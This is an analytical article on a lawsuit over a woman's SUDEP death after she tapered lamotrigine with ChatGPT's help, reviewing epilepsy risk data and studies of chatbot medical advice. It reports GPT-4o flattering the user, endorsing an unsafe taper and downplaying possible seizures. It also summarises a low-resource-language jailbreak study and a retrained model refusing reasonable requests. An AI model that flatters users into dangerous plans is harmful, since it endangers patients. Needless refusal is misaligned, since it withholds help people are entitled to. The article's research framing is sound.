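Nicholas Poolos, her neurologist, told the Times that it would have been malpractice for him to take away a drug that was clearly working, Colliander reports. His objection applies to stopping at any speed. Poolos has a reputation to protect after the death of a patient, but he also knew her history better than any outside expert, and his view is standard in neurology and would have been just as sound if she had survived. The Straits Times, in an AI-generated summary attached to its copy of the Times article, similarly reports that doctors considered the reduction unsafe and liable to trigger seizures.

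A neurologist could have responded to Wan's slow speech by measuring her drug level, trying a small reduction, changing the timing of her doses or moving her gradually to another drug. Lamotrigine generally interferes less with thinking than many anti-seizure drugs, so Poolos might first have looked for another explanation.

Stopping lamotrigine is also hard to undo. According to GSK's copy of the label, doctors should not exceed the recommended starting dose or rate of increase, to limit the risk of a serious rash. Patients who have been off the drug for more than five half-lives generally have to restart at the low starting dose. A half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of the drug in the blood. In adults who take no interacting medicines, lamotrigine's is roughly 25 to 33 hours, so five half-lives come to between five and seven days.

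Wan's doctors took about a year to raise her dose to its final level. When she asked ChatGPT near the end about going back on the drug, she may still have been within the few days after stopping when a doctor could have restored her dose quickly.

### Who dies of SUDEP

Wan's risk was already well above average before she began the taper. *Current perspectives in sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP)* (Mann, Schubert-Bast and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at about 1.1 to 1.6 deaths per 1,000 patients a year for all people with epilepsy, and at 2.6 to 4.8 for those whose seizures persist despite treatment. Wan had tried several drugs and was still having seizures, so the higher range is the better guide to her baseline. The rate peaks among people in their twenties and thirties, and she was 31.

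The risk of SUDEP depends heavily on the type of seizure. In a tonic-clonic seizure, the person loses consciousness and their whole body stiffens, then jerks. In Sweden, the neurologist Olafur Sveinsson and colleagues compared the medical histories of 255 people who died of SUDEP with those of 1,148 matched people with epilepsy. According to CURE Epilepsy's *Clinical Risk Factors in SUDEP* (2020), people who had a tonic-clonic seizure in the previous year had 27 times the risk of those who did not, while people who had only other kinds of seizure had no extra risk. Tonic-clonic seizures at night were associated with a 15-fold risk.

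People with epilepsy who lived alone had five times the risk of sudden unexpected death. In Sveinsson's doctoral thesis, *Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, incidence, circumstances and risk factors*, people who had tonic-clonic seizures and did not share a bedroom had 67 times the risk of people with neither risk factor. About 69% of the risk in that group came from the combination, beyond what each factor would have added separately. Wan seems to have lived alone, since her body lay in her apartment until an acquaintance came to check on her.

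A study of past medical records cannot by itself prove cause, because people who live alone may differ from people who share a bedroom in ways the records don't capture. But *SUDEP update 2026* (Ryvlin and Rheims, 2026) describes a newer American study that followed 2,468 patients forward in time and also found a higher risk among those who lived alone. Their risk was 7.6 times as high, and having at least three convulsive seizures in the past year raised the risk 3.1 times. The second figure is much smaller than the Swedish 27, probably in part because everyone in the American study had epilepsy serious enough for video monitoring. It also rests on only 38 deaths.

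A plausible reason why being alone is so dangerous is that nobody is there to help a sleeping person start breathing again after a seizure. MORTEMUS, an international study published in 2013, examined deaths in hospital units where staff record patients' seizures. The patients stopped breathing after a convulsive seizure, and their hearts stopped afterwards. Mann and colleagues write that touching or speaking to the person after a seizure may help to restore breathing, though the evidence for most preventive measures is weak.

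Wan's taper also contrasts with practice in the monitoring units, where staff often reduce a patient's medication so they can record a seizure and find out where it begins. They keep cameras running and have someone ready to respond, but patients have still died in these units.

Ryvlin and Rheims describe four monitored cases that departed from the usual sequence, in which breathing failed before the heart did but no seizure came first. Three of those patients had recording electrodes inside their skulls, which may have contributed, so the cases are weak evidence about what happens to a person at home. Another patient died after a convulsive seizure despite having had only three seizures in his life. Researchers can identify people at higher risk but can't yet predict which seizure will be fatal.

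### Missed and withdrawn medication

Ryvlin and Rheims cite a collection of reports on 407 SUDEP deaths, 24% of which involved missed or abandoned medication. Most of the reports came from people other than the patients' doctors. Ryvlin and Rheims also cite a separate study that tested blood after death and found a share of 22%. Death after a patient stops taking medication is therefore a familiar kind of SUDEP, though not the most common. The percentages alone don't show that missing medication is dangerous, because many people with epilepsy who survive also miss doses.

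Comparisons between patients are more useful. Healio's *Polytherapy improved medication adherence reduce risk for SUDEP in Swedish cohort* (2020) reports on another analysis by Sveinsson's group, which linked both better adherence and treatment with several drugs to fewer deaths. Sveinsson's thesis reports that people who took levetiracetam, another common anti-seizure drug, on its own had about a tenth of the risk of people who took no anti-seizure drug. The plausible range is 3% to 61% of that risk, so the benefit could be much smaller, and it may not apply to lamotrigine.

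*Ranking the Leading Risk Factors for Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy* (DeGiorgio, Markovic and colleagues, 2017) compared risk factors from studies published over 30 years and ranked them by the size of their effect and how precisely researchers had measured it. According to the editorial *Sudden Death in Epilepsy*, going without drug treatment despite having at least one seizure in the past year ranked third. Wan's situation at the end of her taper was similar.

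The same list includes taking more than three anti-seizure drugs as a risk factor, but this doesn't by itself show that treatment is harmful. Doctors prescribe more drugs to people with worse epilepsy, so simple comparisons like this one confuse the effect of the treatment with that of the illness. When Sveinsson accounted for the frequency of tonic-clonic seizures and other differences, people on three or more drugs had a 69% lower risk.

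Randomized trials largely avoid this problem, because chance decides who gets the treatment. A meta-analysis combined trials in which patients with hard-to-treat epilepsy received either an additional drug or a placebo. Mann and colleagues report that SUDEP was more than seven times as common in the placebo groups. The trials tested adding a drug rather than removing one, and most patients stayed on their other medication. Because SUDEP is rare, even the combined trials contain few cases, and the true ratio could be much higher or lower than seven. Even so, this is the best evidence that effective treatment prevents some of these deaths.

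Swedish researchers found that people who missed medication, lived alone and had tonic-clonic seizures at night had more than 350 times the risk of SUDEP of people who had no tonic-clonic seizures and shared a bedroom. This figure may come up in arguments about the case, but it combines several risk factors, so it does not mean that missing medication alone multiplies the risk by 350. The figure is also high because people in the comparison group hardly ever die of SUDEP.

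### What the blood level can show

A short calculation gives an idea of how long a person would have to go without lamotrigine to reach the 0.64 micrograms per milliliter measured after Wan's death. The body removes the drug in roughly constant proportions, a pattern that pharmacologists call first-order elimination:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/half-life)

C0 is the concentration when the person stops the drug, and C(t) is the concentration after time t. Nobody has published Wan's level on her full dose, so suppose it was 8, a plausible value for someone who takes 400 milligrams a day and no interacting drugs. It would fall to 4 after one half-life, then to 2, 1 and 0.5 after the next three. It would reach 0.64 after about 3.6 half-lives.

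| Assumed level at the last dose | Days to reach 0.64 with a 25-hour half-life | Days to reach 0.64 with a 33-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (bottom of the range) | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 8 (plausible on 400 milligrams a day) | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 14 (top of the range) | 4.6 | 6.1 |

This table is an illustration, not an estimate of when Wan took her last tablet. The middle row describes someone who stops suddenly from the full dose, whereas Wan was reportedly reducing it in steps. If her last step had been 100 milligrams a day, her level would have been nearer 2 when she stopped, and it would have fallen to 0.64 after about two days without the drug. She could also have reached 0.64 without stopping, if she had stayed on around 32 milligrams a day.

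The reading therefore fits the reported plan, which would have brought her dose to zero around February 9, two or three days before she died. It fits an abrupt stop around February 7 or 8 just as well.

Other medicines would change the calculation. Carbamazepine and phenytoin, two older anti-seizure drugs, cut lamotrigine's half-life by about half, and valproate roughly doubles it. Contraceptives that contain estrogen lower lamotrigine levels enough that most women who start or stop taking them need their lamotrigine dose changed, according to the FDA label. Anyone interpreting Wan's result would need a full list of the medicines she was taking.

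The body stops clearing lamotrigine at death, so the relevant period ends when she died, not when her body was found on February 14. Drugs can also leak from the organs into the blood after death and raise the measured concentration, so her level while she was alive could have been even lower than 0.64. The result may also depend on where in the body the examiner drew the sample.

A therapeutic range is also only a guide, because some patients do well below it and others have seizures within it. The best comparison would be Wan's own level when 400 milligrams a day was working, if her doctors ever measured it. Still, a level as low as 0.64 would be hard to explain if she had been taking her full dose.

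### Did the taper cause her death?

A finding of SUDEP means that the postmortem examination showed no toxicological cause of death (Sharma, Whitney and colleagues, 2025, *Sudden unexpected infant death, sudden unexplained death in childhood*). A low level of lamotrigine is not a toxicological cause, so the blood result does not contradict the medical examiner's finding.

Dupré writes that Wan died of a seizure. That is probably right, given how these deaths usually happen, but it is more specific than the reported finding of SUDEP, which can be made with or without evidence of a seizure. The definition of SUDEP excludes documented status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure or a series of seizures without recovery in between, which is another danger of withdrawing medication. With no witness, the examiner could hardly have known how long a final seizure lasted. The distinction between SUDEP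 and status epilepticus matters little to the parents' case, because a prolonged seizure after the taper would also suggest that stopping the drug contributed to his death.

Their medical argument is that Wan cut her dose, her seizures became more frequent or more severe, and one of them stopped her breathing. The blood level strongly supports the first step. Her messages support the second, though nobody confirmed that the episodes were seizures. The Straits Times's copy of the Times article may add some evidence from outside the chats. It opens with a heated call in early February, during which Wan's father heard the phone suddenly go silent. A seizure could explain the silence, but Wan could also have hung up or lost the connection.

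The last step has the least support. The pain Wan described in her final message could have been a headache following a seizure, which is common, but headaches have many other causes. The full autopsy report might mention a bitten tongue or the position of her body, either of which would make a convulsive seizure more likely, although the absence of a bite would not rule one out.

The dispute about causation will probably center on her baseline risk. At the rates that Mann and colleagues give for people whose seizures persist, the chance of SUDEP in any 27-day period is between about 1 in 5,200 and 1 in 2,800. SUDEP was unlikely in those weeks with or without the taper, so the small chance of a coincidence does not settle whether the taper caused her death.

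The likelihood that the taper caused her death depends on how much it multiplied her risk. If it doubled the risk, about half of the deaths among patients in her position would have happened anyway. If it multiplied the risk by seven, as the placebo trials might suggest, about six in seven would not have happened at that time without the taper. These proportions are a rough guide to one person's case, and no study gives the multiplier for someone who goes from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine to none in under four weeks while still having seizures.

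The news coverage does not give Wan's seizure type, which could change the estimate a lot. If she regularly had tonic-clonic seizures on her full dose, her risk was already high, and OpenAI's experts could more easily argue that she could have died anyway. If she had only milder seizures, the Swedish results suggest that her baseline risk was low. A fatal tonic-clonic seizure would then look much more like the result of losing the drug, which can allow a seizure that used to stay in one part of the brain to spread to the whole of it.

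OpenAI can also point to her poor sleep and the stress of losing her job, both of which can bring on seizures, and to the fact that she lived alone. Some of these factors are compatible with the taper being a cause of her death. Being alone makes a seizure more likely to be fatal, though it doesn't cause one, so the same taper was more dangerous for her than for someone with a partner in the room. The withdrawal may also have partly caused her poor sleep.

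In Law360's summary, the parents claim that lamotrigine was keeping their daughter alive. This is too strong if it means that she would certainly have lived had she kept taking it, because the drug lowered her risk without removing it. But on the published evidence, the taper probably contributed to her death, because she was at high risk, had very little of an effective drug in her blood, and had been describing what may well have been seizures for weeks. Poolos's notes should show what kind of seizures she had before January and how often, which would narrow the disagreement more than any general statistic.

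## What tests show about chatbots as medical advisers

Wan's chats can't show how often chatbots give such poor advice, or whether a search engine would have served her better, because they record only what one model told one patient. Controlled studies can help answer both questions, because researchers give the same problem to many people or models and compare the results with doctors' judgments. Some studies tested GPT-4o, but OpenAI updated that model several times without changing its name, so a result from 2024 may not describe the version Wan used in January 2026.

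### Lay users with a chatbot

A model can contain a lot of medical knowledge and still be of little use to a worried person at home. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They collected the data between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches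 or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no human in between:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
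| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

The participants did much worse than the models they used. Fewer than 34.5% of their final answers included a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% identified the right level of care. The control group identified the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Part of the problem was that participants left out information. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the first message gave only some of the important symptoms. Models also answered inconsistently. Two participants described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

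Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether a symptom could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to say. Wan's last message was also narrow. It compared the pain in her head to a fever, and the reply did not mention a possible seizure.

The experiment offers some support for the parents' view that ChatGPT was a poor substitute for a doctor, and it weakens the idea that any chatbot advice is better than a search engine. But the participants were paid £2.25 to act out someone else's illness and had no reason to hope for a particular answer. They were also deciding where to seek help for a new problem, whereas Wan was managing a drug she had taken for a long time. All three models are now outdated, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots, though the way people leave out symptoms is less likely to have changed.

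### Requests that contain a medical mistake

Wan usually came to ChatGPT with an idea of what she wanted to do. A good adviser would have objected to a bad idea, so it matters how readily models go along with mistaken requests.

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would comply with requests based on false claims about drugs. The models could match drugs' brand names to their generic names almost perfectly. The researchers then wrote requests that treated the two names as different drugs. Such a request might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which can't be truthfully explained because they are the same drug. A model that complied was therefore giving false information despite having the knowledge to recognize the error.

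GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama3-70B, the best of the five models, rejected only 21.

Small changes to the instructions made GPT-4o much less compliant. When the researchers told it that it was allowed to reject a request, it rejected 31 of the 50. When they also prompted it to recall the facts about the drugs first, it rejected 47 and correctly explained why. GPT-4o was therefore able to use its knowledge to reject most of the requests when prompted to do so.

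However, the second instruction works only if someone can predict which fact the model will need. For Wan, the instruction would have been something like "recall what happens when a person with active epilepsy stops an effective drug". OpenAI can't write a reminder like this for every drug and illness.

Extra training avoids that problem. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini on 300 illogical drug requests paired with suitable refusals, then tested it on cancer drugs it had not seen in training. Its rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%. The retrained model also refused 5 of 20 reasonable requests in a separate test. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable balance because the model explained its refusals. Refusing a quarter of reasonable requests would be a serious drawback in a health chatbot used by millions of people.

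These models are also out of date, and the test used single messages with a clear logical error. Wan's request was less obviously wrong, because anti-seizure drugs can slow speech and patients sometimes reduce their dose under supervision. A model that fails the easy test will probably struggle with the harder one, but the 50-out-of-50 result doesn't measure how likely GPT-4o would be to endorse a plan like hers.

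### Recognizing an emergency

In January 2026, the month Wan began her taper, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for health questions. Wan's reported chats were with GPT-4o in the ordinary app, so tests of ChatGPT Health concern a different, newer product. They still show how OpenAI's health tool handled dangerous symptoms at about the time she died.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT Health triages patients, or sorts them by how urgently they need care, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the product. The researchers wrote 60 short patient stories across 21 areas of medicine. Three physicians independently assigned each case to one of four levels of urgency, according to the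 American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The researchers varied each story in 16 ways, such as by changing the patient's race or gender, which gave 960 responses.

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency but badly on the most and least urgent ones. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and care that was too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases. The summary in epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) presents the shares of correct answers, 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies, as if they were error rates.

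The tool recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, which have well-known warning signs. The emergencies it missed included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and early respiratory failure. For some of these patients, it recommended evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that in one case of early respiratory failure, the tool described the danger correctly in its explanation but still advised waiting.

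Wan's symptoms look more like the emergencies the tool missed. Someone who didn't know about her epilepsy and the taper could easily have explained away her lost time, but the chat contained both facts.

ChatGPT Health was also much more likely to shift toward recommending less urgent care when someone in the story played down the symptoms. The odds ratio was 11.7, which would raise a 5% chance of such a shift to about 38%. In Wan's chats, much of the playing down came from ChatGPT's own earlier replies, and the triage test did not examine the effect of such replies.

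The 960 responses came from only 60 stories, each in 16 versions, so they are weaker evidence than 960 separate stories would be. A single story that the tool misjudged in every version would add 16 errors. The cases were also deliberately difficult, so the results can't establish how often ordinary users get bad advice. OpenAI has since changed the models in ChatGPT, and the failure rate may now be much lower. But the test shows that in early 2026 poor recognition of emergencies was not confined to GPT-4o.

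### HealthBench and comparisons with doctors

OpenAI's main public measure of health advice is HealthBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) it introduced in May 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to build 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The simulated users are patients or health workers.

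Doctors wrote a separate list of criteria, or rubric, for each conversation. There are 48,562 criteria in all, covering matters such as accuracy, clear communication and following instructions. Another model, GPT-4.1, reads each reply and decides which criteria it meets. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* explains that the score compares the points earned with the highest possible total:

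score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

Criteria that describe things a reply should not do carry negative points. Suppose a user with epilepsy reports losing time after cutting her medication. A rubric for this case might give 10 points for telling her to get urgent medical help and 5 for asking when she last took the drug, and deduct 8 for calling the episode harmless. A reply that told her to get help but didn't ask about the drug would score 10 out of 15, or 67%. One that asked about the drug but called the episode harmless would score −3 out of 15, or −20%.

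GPT-4o did badly on this benchmark. In a chart that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models in August 2025, GPT-4o scored 32.0%, compared with 59.8% for o3, one of the company's reasoning models. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0% and o3 scored 31.6%. Answers can lose points as well as earn them, so a score of zero doesn't mean every answer was worthless. Still, about five months before Wan's taper, OpenAI's own test showed that the company had a much better model for health questions than the one she was using.

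Newer models have improved further. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 18, 2026) compared doctors with GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users. OpenAI asked doctors to write answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A second panel of doctors then judged a total of 3,500 responses from the first group and the models.

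The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the doctors on every criterion. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* notes that the model also beat GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs than either the doctors or the older models, and it more often asked for information it needed. Missed warning signs and a failure to ask for needed information were two of the main problems in Wan's final exchange. The result supports OpenAI's statement, in its reply to the lawsuit, that newer models are better at recognizing urgent situations.

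OpenAI also monitors real health conversations and reports that the share of responses with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. That is a large improvement, but factual errors are only one kind of failure. A reply can encourage a patient to continue with a bad plan while making few factual claims that a monitor could check.

Models also do well on tasks for professionals. GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors on HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of clinical work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Those doctors, too, had unlimited time and access to the web. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 63.4% on the same benchmark, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 32.0%, because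 HealthBench Professional has different tasks.

All this is strong evidence that current models can write better answers to health questions than many doctors. But care involves more than written answers. Wan's neurologist knew her history and could order a blood test, call her back to the clinic or refuse to prescribe. The doctors in OpenAI's comparison could do none of this, so the comparison leaves out some of the most useful things a doctor could have done for her.

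Models with a high average score can also give occasional bad answers. TechRound reports that when OpenAI gave models the same HealthBench question 16 times, the worst score could be a third lower than the average. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical models, reports that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

Rare failures matter more to someone who asks again and again. Suppose a model wrongly dismissed a dangerous symptom in only 2% of its replies, and that each reply was independent of the others. For a user who raised 158 worries, as Wan did, the chance of at least one such reply would be:

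1 − 0.98^158 ≈ 96%

The user would get about three bad answers on average. In a real conversation, each reply depends partly on the earlier ones, so the bad answers could cluster.

HealthBench would not detect such a cluster. Most of its conversations are short, and the model being tested writes only the final reply. The test supplies any earlier replies, so it doesn't measure how a model responds to the consequences of its own advice. In Wan's case, the consequences of ChatGPT's advice built up over nearly four weeks.

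### Disclaimers and long conversations

Disclaimers saying that a chatbot is not a doctor or that its answer does not replace medical advice used to be much more common. In a 2025 analysis of safety messages in medical AI, Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou gave successive generations of models the same medical questions and images. Among the models from 2022, more than 26% of answers to questions included a disclaimer. By 2025 the figure was below 1%. Questions about drug interactions were among the least likely to get one.

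More disclaimers might not have protected Wan, who continued with the taper despite occasional advice to talk to her doctors. A standard sentence at the end of every answer is also easy to ignore. The chatbot would have been more useful if it had stopped supplying doses and said that her lost time might be a seizure. The decline in disclaimers suggests that companies have become more relaxed about medical advice, but it is weaker evidence that a disclaimer would have saved her.

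Research on long conversations fits the complaint more closely. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models performed 39% worse on average when they received the instructions for a task bit by bit over several messages than when they received them all at once. Models often made an early assumption and then relied on it even after new information should have changed the answer.

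The tasks included programming and mathematics, not medical advice, and current models are considerably stronger. But ChatGPT's answer about resuming lamotrigine fits the same pattern, because it kept to the plan despite Wan's new symptoms.

User pressure is another difficulty. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues studied ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in medical conversations where a simulated user disagreed more and more forcefully. Earlier studies often recorded only whether a model eventually reversed its answer. Kim and colleagues measured how much the model resisted the user's position at every turn, so their method can detect a gradual retreat as well as a sudden reversal. It would be useful for studying Wan's first long conversation about the taper, in which advice to see a doctor gave way to praise over several hours.

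In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew. It was discussing users in mental distress, and its example concerned suicide, but the explanation isn't specific to suicide. The statement makes it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have expected a warning to fade during hours of talk about medication, whether or not it knew about this particular danger.

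### Did writing in Chinese make a difference?

The complaint alleges that GPT-4o was less likely to refuse Wan's requests because she wrote in Chinese. This is plausible in principle, because companies do much of their safety training and testing in English, and a model may not apply that training equally well in every language.

The best-known evidence comes from an older model and openly harmful requests. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated 520 such requests into other languages. In English, fewer than 1% got a harmful answer. An attacker who could try four languages with little written material online, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded with 79% of the requests. With four widely used languages, including Mandarin Chinese, the figure was about 11%.

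Chinese therefore belongs to the group in which GPT-4's safeguards worked fairly well. The gap between 1% and 11% gives the parents some support, but the larger figure combines four languages, so the rate for Chinese alone was lower. The requests also concerned things like crimes and weapons, which models are trained to refuse in any language. A question about taking less of a prescribed drug is ordinary, and a model might well answer it in English too.

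The difference is easier to believe for medical accuracy. In *Better to Ask in English* (2024), Yiqiao Jin and colleagues asked models health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5, the main model they tested, answered less accurately and less consistently in the other languages than in English. That model is several generations old, so its mistakes can't establish how well GPT-4o handled Chinese two years later.

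English-speaking users were also exposed to this kind of failure. Bean and colleagues ran their experiment in English, as did Chen and colleagues, whose requests GPT-4o accepted every time. On this evidence, writing in Chinese may have made matters somewhat worse for Wan, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the advice she got.

If OpenAI still has the GPT-4o version Wan used, it could test the allegation directly by running her messages and a careful English translation through that model many times. The translation would need to include the earlier conversation, because its tone affects each new reply. If refusals and warnings were clearly more common in English, that would support the allegation much more strongly than any general study can.

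### From short tests to months of use

None of these studies followed a patient who used one chatbot every day, came to think of it as a friend and changed her medication on its advice. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study each worked through at most two scenarios. Wan had been using ChatGPT for almost three years when she asked about lamotrigine.

This affects the user as well as the model. A new user may check a surprising answer elsewhere, but someone who has had thousands of useful answers about insurance forms and job applications has a reason to trust the next one. Those answers are weak evidence of the chatbot's judgment on epilepsy. Wan also wanted the taper to work. A volunteer reading an invented story has nothing comparable at stake and may find it easier to accept unwelcome advice.

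The differences don't all favor the parents. A long chat history gives a chatbot information it lacks in a short test, so a model that used Wan's history well could have recognized her symptoms sooner than a stranger would. Long use also gives people time to notice a chatbot's mistakes, so Wan may have understood its limits better than a test participant who used it for ten minutes.

Researchers could not ethically assign epilepsy patients to months of uncontrolled medication advice and wait to see who had seizures. But they could learn a lot from existing conversations, with consent from the users or, in a case like this, the family. For example, they could have GPT-4o and several newer models write many replies to each of the 158 worries in Wan's record, both with the full history up to that point and with only her latest message. Doctors who did not know which model wrote each reply could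 then judge whether it recognized the danger.

If GPT-4o gave safe answers to the isolated messages but unsafe ones with the history included, the length and content of the conversation would be the likely cause. If it gave unsafe answers both times, the problem would be more its basic medical judgment. Running the same experiment on newer models would show whether they would have warned her, but not whether she would have listened, because a different answer in January would have changed what she wrote afterwards.

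## GPT-4o's tendency to agree with users, and OpenAI's response

In January 2026, when Wan asked ChatGPT about taking less lamotrigine, OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to GPT-4o for making the model too agreeable and had published two explanations of what went wrong. Those explanations, together with research on other models, show fairly well how a chatbot can learn to approve of a bad plan, but they provide much less information about the version of GPT-4o that answered her.

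### How training on approval rewards agreement

A newly built language model can continue a piece of text but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains such a model to be an assistant. Staff first train it on examples of ideal responses written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, as well as whether users like it.

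People can't score every response, so developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would choose. If the people who make the comparisons slightly favor replies that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference too. The chatbot then learns to produce responses that score well, so it can learn to agree with users without anyone intending it.

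A small example shows how far a slight preference can go. Suppose a user writes that he has started skipping his blood pressure pills, feels great and assumes that's fine. One reply approves and another tells him to call his doctor. Out of 100 raters, 60 choose the approving reply. In a simplified version of the standard method, training changes the odds of an approving reply like this:

new odds = old odds × (60/40)^(1/β)

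The setting β controls how closely training holds the model to its earlier behavior, and a smaller β allows more change. If the model approved 20% of the time before this training (odds of 0.25), it approves about 65% of the time afterward with β at 0.2 (odds of about 1.9). With β at 0.1, it approves about 94% of the time, although 40 of the 100 raters preferred the cautious reply.

These numbers are invented, and companies combine several signals partly to prevent this. But there is good evidence for the starting assumption. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred.

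Timing makes the problem worse for medical advice. A user can press the thumbs-up button within seconds, whereas a bad decision about medication may take weeks to cause harm. A reply that calmed Wan late at night could have earned approval long before anyone knew whether it was right. (Whether she ever used the button is unknown.)

### The launch and the April 2025 update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 for both free users and subscribers. The launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), lists tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, persuade people or act autonomously. OpenAI rated the overall risk "medium", the highest level at which its rules allowed a release. More than 70 outside experts also looked for problems in areas such as social psychology, bias and misinformation.

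The announcement doesn't mention tests of medical advice. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a longer report on the model's testing that followed in August 2024, shows that the model did well on medical exam questions. OpenAI also warned there that users might form social relationships with the model and need less contact with other people, which it treated as a subject for further study. Wan's parents describe something very similar in their daughter.

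Cara (2026), in *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice*, reports that this lawsuit and similar ones accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o out without proper safety testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had compressed some of the tests into about a week, though OpenAI denied cutting corners. Those tests concerned catastrophic risks, so longer tests would probably not have revealed how the model would respond to a patient who wanted to stop an epilepsy drug. OpenAI also changed GPT-4o repeatedly between its launch and Wan's taper. The alleged rush therefore explains little about her chats unless OpenAI's records show that the company also cut medical testing short.

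By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. One of them began reaching users on April 24 and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI later wrote that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, staff had noticed the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

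OpenAI's account of the cause closely matches the general mechanism. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights of the two signals can be enough to change which reply scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores a cautious reply 0.6 points above an approving one, while the thumbs data scores the approving reply 0.9 points higher. The cautious reply wins by 0.15 points if the main signal has 70% of the weight, but the approving reply wins by the same margin if the two signals have equal weight. These figures are illustrative, because OpenAI has not published the real weights.

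OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation published a few days earlier, also attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In it, the company admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the longer post, it said that the chatbot's memory of a user had sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Both points are relevant to Wan because he had a long chat history.

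Before its release, the update generally scored well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic, because people would be expected to enjoy a flattering model.

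In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's personality or reliability block a launch. It also publicly acknowledged that many people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", a use that had been less common a year earlier and that made the model's tendency to agree with users dangerous.

The April update is nevertheless a poor explanation for what happened to Wan. It was in use for only about four days. The antidepressant conversations in the complaint began in May 2025, after the rollback, and the taper began more than eight months after the rollback. If GPT-4o wrote the reply approving of secretly cut tablets, it was a version that OpenAI considered more balanced.

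### Research on agreement and dependence

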